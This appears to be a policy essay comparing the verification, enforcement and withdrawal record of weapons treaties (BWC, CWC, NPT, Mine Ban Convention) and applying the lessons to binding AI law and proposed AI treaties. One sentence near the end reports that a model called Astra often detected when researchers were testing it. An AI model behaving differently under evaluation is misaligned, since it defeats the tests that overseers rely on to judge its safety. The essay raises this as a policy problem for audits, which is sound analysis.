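Most states belong to both the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. Each treaty bans a whole class of weapon, but only the CWC requires detailed declarations and has inspectors to check them. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme while a party to the BWC. Under the CWC, eight states declared chemical arsenals and destroyed them under inspection, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Comparing the two treaties is the closest thing in arms control to a controlled experiment on verification, but they differ in other ways too, so it is hard to tell how much verification explains the different outcomes.

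### Two bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. After it entered into force in 1975, parties had nine months to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

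One of those five, the Soviet Union, violated the treaty from the start. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business and employed tens of thousands of people, many of them working on weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected otherwise but had no right to inspect the site. Wasil and colleagues note that it took defectors to expose the programme. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the ban took effect, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

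From 1995 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the BWC. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared for its companies' commercial secrets. American officials also argued that inspectors would miss a hidden programme, since a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria. That may be true of a small programme, but Biopreparat had dozens of sites, and routine visits would at least have made it harder to hide.

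The CWC, in force since 1997, gives outsiders much more to check. Each party declares its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, as well as civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction of the weapons and plants and visit the civilian factories. A party that suspects an undeclared site can request a challenge inspection. The accused state cannot refuse it, and according to Wasil and colleagues it can begin within 12 hours of notification. No party requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have been reluctant to reveal their intelligence, or to accuse another state in public and then find nothing.

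The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapon, one of its own munitions, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports that Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. Together they had held almost all of the total. The convention had set a deadline of 2007 and allowed extensions only until 2012. The United States needed several extensions (Nayan, 2023, *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States*).

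Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus that August led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. International investigators later found that Syrian government forces had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, where 43 people died. Syria had therefore kept or remade some of what it had promised to give up. Inspectors had already noticed gaps in its declaration, but they could not force the government to fill them.

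The parties' response was slow. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN body that was assigning blame for the attacks. In June 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame itself, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step stopped Bashar al-Assad's government, which stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

Smaller attacks have occurred elsewhere. In 2017 assassins killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader with the nerve agent VX at an airport in Malaysia. A year later somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed what the chemical was. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement and had by then destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared.

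Inspectors explain only part of the difference between the 72,000 tonnes of weapons destroyed under the chemical treaty and the secret programme that lasted almost two decades under the biological one. The chemical treaty also came later, after the Cold War had ended, when both big owners already wanted to get rid of ageing and hazardous stocks. Chemical arsenals are also bulkier than biological ones, which makes them easier to verify. The inspectors' clearest contribution was to give each side grounds to believe that the other's declared stockpile was gone. They did much less about undeclared weapons, and even in Syria they could report discrepancies but not resolve them.

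### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The BWC and CWC impose the same ban on all members, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith and to help others use nuclear energy peacefully. All other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. It joined anyway in 1995. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

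States without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that the IAEA runs. A state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and compare it with the operators' records. The agency designs its checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that could go almost directly into a weapon, it aims to detect a loss within about a month, so it inspects frequently where a state could make a bomb quickly.

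The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 showed that inspectors who checked only declared material could miss a parallel effort. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol, which gives its inspectors more information and access to more places. Most parties have adopted it, but it is voluntary. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran, and IAEA inspectors followed up.

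The IAEA cannot punish violations itself. Its 35-member board reports them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Council sanctioned Iran, which in 2015 agreed to strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, although Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then gradually stopped complying. A state offered a reward for accepting limits has to consider whether the other side will still deliver it after its next election.

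### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted safeguards only in 1992. Inspectors soon found that its account of the plutonium it had produced did not match their samples, and they asked to visit two suspicious sites. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for oil and two power reactors.

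The deal broke down in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since only one day of its earlier notice period remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The other parties never agreed whether this was a valid withdrawal. Finke states that the United Nations does not recognise it. At an NPT meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether the country was absent or no longer a member. North Korea's government had already expelled the inspectors, so the legal question made little practical difference to it.

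During its years as a party to the treaty, North Korea had a reactor, a plant to extract plutonium and trained staff, all of which the treaty permits under safeguards. The notice period for withdrawal gave other states little time because North Korea had done most of the work toward a weapon before it withdrew. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American research institute, therefore called for the parties to "clarify and tighten the terms" of withdrawal. Others have suggested requiring a state that leaves to return the nuclear equipment it obtained as a member or keep it under inspection. The parties have adopted neither idea.

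### Whether the NPT made the difference

No country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the NPT and its safeguards, and only North Korea left the treaty in its first fifty years. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives these as the main points in the treaty's favour. They are encouraging, but states choose whether to join, and those that never wanted nuclear weapons have the least reason to refuse, so the record may partly reflect which states joined rather than the treaty's effect on them.

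Simply comparing members with non-members could make a treaty look effective even if it had changed nothing. Suppose 20 of 100 states want nuclear weapons, and half of those 20 will start a programme whatever they have signed. All 80 uninterested states join the treaty, and so do four of the interested ones. Two of the 84 members then start a programme, or about 2%, compared with eight of the 16 states outside, or 50%.

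Researchers have tried to correct for this by comparing states with similar rivals, alliances and industrial capacity, but their results vary. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) reviewed found less proliferation among members of the treaty, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

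Fuhrmann and Lupu's own study goes further than most of these by estimating each state's prior willingness to make such commitments from its record with related treaties. After allowing for that, they still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They suggest two reasons: inspections and meetings deter cheating by revealing what others are doing, and a treaty strengthens people inside a government who oppose a weapons programme.

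Their correction is only as accurate as their measure of willingness, which cannot capture everything a government privately intends. Nuclear programmes are also rare, so a few contested cases can change the result. I think the treaty probably reduced proliferation, but nobody can say by how much.

### Fifty-three treaties and one promising feature

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, asked the same question about treaties in general. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines estimates from separate studies into an average. Of the six fields studied, only trade and finance had treaties that consistently achieved their aims. In the other five (environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime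 affairs and security), the average effect was not distinguishable from zero.

The team also tested four features that drafters could add to a treaty. Transparency provisions make states share information, and oversight provisions let somebody monitor those states. Complaint procedures settle grievances. Enforcement provisions let a court, committee or other authority impose a specific consequence, such as a fine or expulsion from the treaty body. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only enforcement was associated with better results outside trade and finance. Trade and finance treaties did well with or without enforcement provisions.

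The finding on enforcement is based on only 53 treaties, according to an interview with Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and Down To Earth's *More harm than good* breaks that number down by field.

| Field | Treaties | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, then, only two treaties had enforcement, and both concerned the environment. They may have done better because of the enforcement or for some other reason, such as cheap substitutes for what they restricted. Two treaties are too few to tell which, however many studies examined them.

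The study has even less evidence on security treaties. Press accounts of it name at least six human rights treaties and one humanitarian treaty among the 28, and at least one more must be maritime. That leaves at most 20 security treaties, and probably far fewer. None of them had enforcement, so Hoffman and colleagues are extrapolating from other fields when they advise adding it to security treaties. Their average is also weak evidence about any particular arms treaty.

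The finding that oversight makes no difference seems to contradict the history of the BWC and CWC. Human rights treaties may explain the conflict. If a committee reports that one government tortures its citizens, other governments cannot sensibly respond by torturing theirs, so the report triggers no automatic response. In arms control, a report that one side is building missiles gives the other side a reason to stop limiting its own weapons. Oversight can therefore be essential in arms control even if it is useless in human rights treaties.

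Selection is a problem here as well. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which does not deal with child labour, was associated with less. The Convention may have harmed children, for instance by giving repressive governments undeserved credit, as Poirier and Hoffman propose. It seems at least as likely that the studies did not fully separate the effects of the treaties from those of the kinds of states that joined them.

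Treaties had larger effects when few countries negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators have to weaken the wording to satisfy each extra government. Effects were also larger around the time of signature. Hoffman, in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, reports much smaller effects at ratification and none at entry into force. He takes this as evidence that treaties work by changing what governments consider normal. But governments may also sign after they have decided to change course, in which case the signature did not cause the change.

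### Help or pressure

If treaties change behaviour, drafters need to know whether to focus on assistance or penalties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly keep their agreements, for three reasons. A treaty reflects states' interests, since they negotiated it and could have refused to sign. Once it exists, officials follow it by default because reconsidering every obligation would waste time. Governments also generally feel obliged to keep their word.

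On this view, states that fail to comply have usually not decided to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack money or skilled staff, or the change may take longer than the treaty allowed. Sanctions would be a poor remedy for these problems, and they are expensive for the states that impose them. Chayes and Chayes instead recommend openness, help and procedures for settling disputes over what the treaty means. They also think a treaty can work without perfect compliance, as long as compliance stays at an acceptable level.

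Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply because most treaties require little of them. They define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what a state would have done anyway. A shallow treaty needs no enforcement. As treaties get deeper, states gain more by cheating, so the penalties have to grow. A high rate of compliance therefore does not show how states would treat a more demanding agreement.

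An example with invented numbers shows why deeper cuts need longer suspensions. Suppose a treaty requires every party to cut some activity by *d* per cent, and each party gains 2*d* a year if all comply. A party that secretly ignores the cut saves 0.1*d*² before the others find out, which rises faster than *d* because the first cuts are the easiest. The others then suspend the agreement for *n* years, and the cheat loses 2*dn*. Complying is worthwhile as long as 2*dn* is at least 0.1*d*², so *d* can be no larger than 20*n*. A suspension of one year supports a cut of up to 20%, while a cut of 60% needs three years. For a cut of 5%, three months is enough, and an observer could easily conclude that such a treaty enforces itself.

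The history of chemical disarmament supports both sides. The United States missed its deadline by eleven years, but nobody seriously thought it wanted to keep the weapons. Residents near the depots opposed incineration, so engineers had to develop other methods. Russia lacked money, and Germany alone contributed more than €350 million towards destroying declared stocks, including Russia's, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*. Such help achieved what sanctions could not have, but it would have been useless against Assad or Biopreparat, because both broke the rules on purpose.

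The NPT also fits the second theory fairly well. The treaty is shallow for most members, because they did not want nuclear weapons. It was deep for Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran, and the IAEA found all four in violation. But South Africa also gave up a great deal when it joined, and it kept its commitment without anyone having to punish it.

Depth is hard to measure, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. This weakens the second theory, because a critic can call any successful treaty shallow afterwards. The Montreal Protocol looks like a counterexample to a strict version of either theory. It required states to end a large industry, and it combined a fund for poorer countries with trade restrictions on states outside the treaty.

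An agreement that has neither may change little. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined a voluntary code that asks rich countries not to drain poorer ones of doctors and nurses. Four years after its adoption, most officials and experts interviewed in four high-income countries knew of no significant change it had caused. The study cites three conditions that an agreement with social aims needs in order to work: incentives that match the participants' interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise breaches, and organised groups that press for action.

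Drafters need to understand why the states that matter most might break the agreement. Money and technical advice help a state that wants to comply and cannot, but a state that would gain from racing ahead will take the money and race anyway. A treaty on frontier AI would mostly face the second problem, because it would restrain technically capable states from doing something they consider very valuable.

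### Choices in the text

A drafter can influence some of this through the wording. The table compares the texts of the four treaties discussed in this section.

| | NPT | BWC | CWC | Mine Ban Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1968 | 1972 | 1993 | 1997 |
| In force | 1970 | 1975 | 1997 | 1999 |
| Ratifications needed | 43, including three named states | 22, including three named states | Any 65 | Any 40 |
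| Standing inspectorate | IAEA | None | OPCW | None |
| Limits on transfers and trade | Nuclear powers may not transfer weapons to anyone; nuclear goods only under safeguards | Bans transfers of the weapons and banned agents to anyone | Bans weapon transfers to anyone; limits trade in listed chemicals with outsiders | Bans mine transfers to anyone |
| Notice before leaving | 3 months | 3 months | 90 days | 6 months, and not during a war |

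A precise treaty can define what it bans by list or by purpose. With a list, companies and inspectors know exactly what to look for, but a chemist can invent something that is not on it. The CWC uses both. It bans any toxic chemical that a state holds for a forbidden purpose, including any invented after the treaty was written. Separate lists, called schedules, set out which chemicals a state must declare and in what amounts. Novichok agents were not on the schedules at the time of the Salisbury attack, but using them as weapons was already illegal. The parties added them to the schedules in 2019. A treaty on AI could likewise pair a general ban on dangerous training with a list of declared thresholds, so that the ban would still apply if a threshold became outdated.

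Drafters must decide which states have to ratify a treaty before it takes effect. The test ban of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and still lacks nine of those ratifications. The CWC needed any 65 states, and took effect without Russia, which ratified within months. A low number lets a treaty take effect sooner but can leave out the states that matter. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, which prohibits antipersonnel mines, has never bound the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan. The NPT took a middle path by naming only the three powers that had sponsored it. For a technology that two countries dominate, naming those two would give each a veto, but a treaty without them would achieve little anyway.

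A treaty's amendment rules determine how quickly it can keep up with technology. An amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every recognised nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board, and states must then ratify it. The NPT has never been amended. The CWC has a faster procedure for changing its technical annexes than for changing its main text. Under the faster procedure, a change that the Executive Council recommends takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. The Montreal Protocol similarly lets a majority tighten existing schedules.

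Another method is to begin with a general framework and add duties later in protocols. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how the tobacco control convention did this. Its members adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, but it didn't enter into force until 2018. A six-year delay is far too long for AI, even if it is acceptable for cigarette smuggling. Each protocol also needs its own ratifications, so states can accept the vague framework and refuse the duties.

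Offering benefits to members helps bring in states that expect to lose from a ban. The NPT offers nuclear technology, and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry and promises help to members under chemical attack. But such benefits may also make it easier for a state to build the weapon. Some researchers have found that states that received sensitive nuclear assistance became more likely to seek or acquire a bomb. An AI treaty that shared model weights or advanced chips would have the same problem. Letting members use a finished model through a supervised service would give away less.

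Penalties for non-members can persuade even a superpower to join a treaty. The CWC bars members from trading the most dangerous listed chemicals with non-members, and since 2000 the ban has also covered a second list of chemicals with wider industrial uses. American chemical companies expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports if the United States stayed out, so they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The United States ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. The penalty had little effect on states with stronger reasons to stay out. Four countries, including North Korea, Egypt and Israel, had still not joined when the last declared stocks had been destroyed in 2023.

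### Leaving a treaty

States can sometimes withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they normally cannot, but there are exceptions if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state using either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. A state can also claim that circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis for its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks such a change might include an outside state coming close to overtaking the signatories in AI.

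Most drafters include an exit clause because governments are more willing to join a treaty they can leave. The big weapons treaties have short notice periods, with the NPT, BWC and CWC all requiring about three months. Finke reports that only about 28% of a sample of 86 agreements had notice periods shorter than four months. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, a survey by the Congressional Research Service, records that the United States used such clauses to leave the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

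A state can also stop complying without leaving. In August 2022, Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. The following February it "suspended" its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty has a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. Russia thus escaped inspections and avoided blame for ending the treaty.

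### The landmine withdrawals of 2025

The Mine Ban Convention is a good test of durability because its members had treated the ban as permanent and had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines by the 2020s. The convention allows no reservations, but it has no inspectors and no penalties beyond public criticism. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland soon announced that it planned to leave too. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. The three Baltic states gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. Their withdrawals took effect between late December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the separate convention on cluster munitions in March 2025.

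The threat had grown, which made mines more valuable militarily, since they can slow an invading army along a border that a small country cannot fully garrison. The other side was also free to use them. Five democracies with generally good records of compliance left within a year of one another, although the legal ban had lasted a quarter of a century. This is roughly what one would expect from CNAS's finding that states keep weapons they consider effective.

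The law did affect how they left. Each government had to obtain parliamentary approval, explain its reasons to the other parties and wait six months, during which the ban still applied. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines, so they had to buy or make new ones. The earlier decommissioning may have slowed them more than the notice period did.

About 160 states remained in the convention after the five withdrew. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay, so it is hard to attribute the withdrawals to geography alone, though Norway's border is short and remote. Most of the other remaining members face no comparable threat, so their continued membership is weak evidence of how they would behave if they did.

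Ukraine's case was different because it was fighting a full-scale war when it decided to leave the convention, which it had joined in 2006. Under the convention, if a withdrawing state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, the withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. The drafters wanted to prevent states from leaving during a war, when a ban on a weapon matters most. In July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation. Several parties objected that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they could not prevent it, and few governments wanted to punish a country defending itself against invasion.

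## Binding law on AI, in force and proposed

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI model may be. The strongest binding rules are European, and several American states have passed weaker ones. The United States and China have made only non-binding commitments to each other. The detailed proposals for a treaty come from researchers and campaigners rather than governments.

| Instrument | Legally binding? | Can it stop a model? |
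|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, on the EU market |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | On states that ratify it, once it is in force | No, but parties must consider banning some uses |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No |
| Leaders' call for control of frontier AI, September 2026 | No | No |
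| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | No |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | No, and unwritten | No |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, apply to the models behind most chatbots. All providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

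The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The risks include help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect.

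A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign still have the same legal duties.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and tell the provider to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk. It can also tell the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market, so a company could dispute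 how early the Commission may step in. The Act also excludes AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

The Commission cannot itself switch off a model, so it relies on fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of at most €600 million, and might accept it if keeping the model on the market was worth more.

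So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

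*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Reports up to early December mention no fine and no restriction on a general-purpose model.

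In an open letter that Uuk describes, three advocacy groups urged the Commission to go further, calling for evaluations, market removal and fines. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to check. But enforcement could provoke a political backlash. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

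The EU has already amended the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, such as publishing a report on each new model and telling the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation,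 which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

California's law does not let the state stop a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. They will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

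These laws give regulators information they could use to justify stronger rules, but developers still decide whether to release a model. The laws are also vulnerable to federal action. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. His order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one and a court could strike one down.

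The federal government can act much faster without a law written for AI models. Its June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the model offline for everyone the same day.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and had fewer than five by mid-2025.

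The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI could threaten them. Parties must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures", so a party could regulate frontier developers lightly.

The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. This exemption would probably cover most frontier training.

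One clause of the convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party makes this judgement itself and can decide to do nothing. The parties will meet and report on what they have done, but no court or inspectorate will enforce the convention.

### Promises without legal force

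On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that lied to the public about its audits might still face a deception claim under consumer law.

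Eight days earlier, the leaders of Finland and Norway had launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories were 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators, and they asked governments for common standards and reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

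The call does not set those thresholds or create the institution, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out. It also does not ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. More than 30 leaders had endorsed it by the end of October. The United States and China were not among the original signatories.

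Instead, the United States and China set up their own channel. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct line for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* contrasts this uncertainty with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up when both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like. The channel would be more useful with a short list of events that each side must report, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control.

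Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

This understanding is weak by every measure Abbott and colleagues use. It creates no legal obligation, nobody has defined "major" or "involved", and no third party can interpret it. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after a few seconds would arguably satisfy it. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders could rely on such recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions humans must make. The understanding also does not restrict how either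 country trains its models.

### Two proposals for a treaty

Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons why national laws are not enough: the AI supply chain is global, so verification requires cooperation; harm can cross borders; and competition encourages states to neglect safety. Their review found that earlier proposals would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range.

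Their own proposal, a conditional AI safety treaty, would let development continue unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would instead ban large training runs from the start. It includes a draft text with commentary on each article.

| | MIRI draft | Conditional AI safety treaty |
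|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Approval needed above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for further training of older models | Safety institutes choose and revise it |
| Main duty | Stop training and research that could lead to superintelligence | Submit models, security and management to audits |
| Membership | Led by the United States and China, open to others | Must include the United States and China |
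| Institutions | A two-member Executive Council and a technical body | A network of national safety institutes, perhaps with international inspectors |
| Who can order a pause | The technical body, subject to the Council | The institutes judge the risk, and the state enforces the pause |
| Penalties | Extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, sanctions, "protective actions" | None specified |
| States outside | Little or no access to AI chips and the equipment to make them | No rule, though trade could reward membership |

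Some completed training runs already exceed the limit in MIRI's proposed ban. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. The draft allows people to keep using such models but restricts training them further, because nobody can recall published weights. It also lets the technical body exempt safe applications, such as medical technology.

The draft would also require owners to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second in low-precision training, so they reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner could therefore break the approval rule unnoticed but would struggle to complete a banned run, at least until better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous.

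For that reason MIRI would also restrict research that makes training much more efficient. Officials would then have to judge whether a scientific idea would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence. MIRI cites the American practice of treating information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody creates it, but acknowledges that it is unresolved whether applying this rule to private researchers is constitutional.

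The draft's Executive Council decides by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. This is a serious weakness, because if the United States suspected a secret Chinese data centre, China could veto both the inspection and any ruling that it had broken the agreement. The Soviet Union could likewise have vetoed an investigation of its biological weapons. Each country would still have its own intelligence agencies and a veto over training runs that need approval. But a rule barring the accused state from voting on its own inspection would be stronger, though it is unclear whether either government would sign it.

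The conditional treaty would require less and leave more undecided. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would evaluate a model at intervals during development and could examine its internals as well as its answers. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management.

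The treaty would therefore rely on tests that are not yet adequate for it. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Auditors might block every powerful model because they could not be sure it was safe, or approve models because they had found nothing wrong. Astra would have been difficult to judge because it could often detect when researchers were testing it.

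National loyalty is another problem. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. An American institute would then decide whether to stop an American company, and a Chinese body whether to stop a Chinese one, each knowing that a pause might help the other country. Joint audits would reduce this bias but expose more trade secrets.

### Would binding international law be premature?

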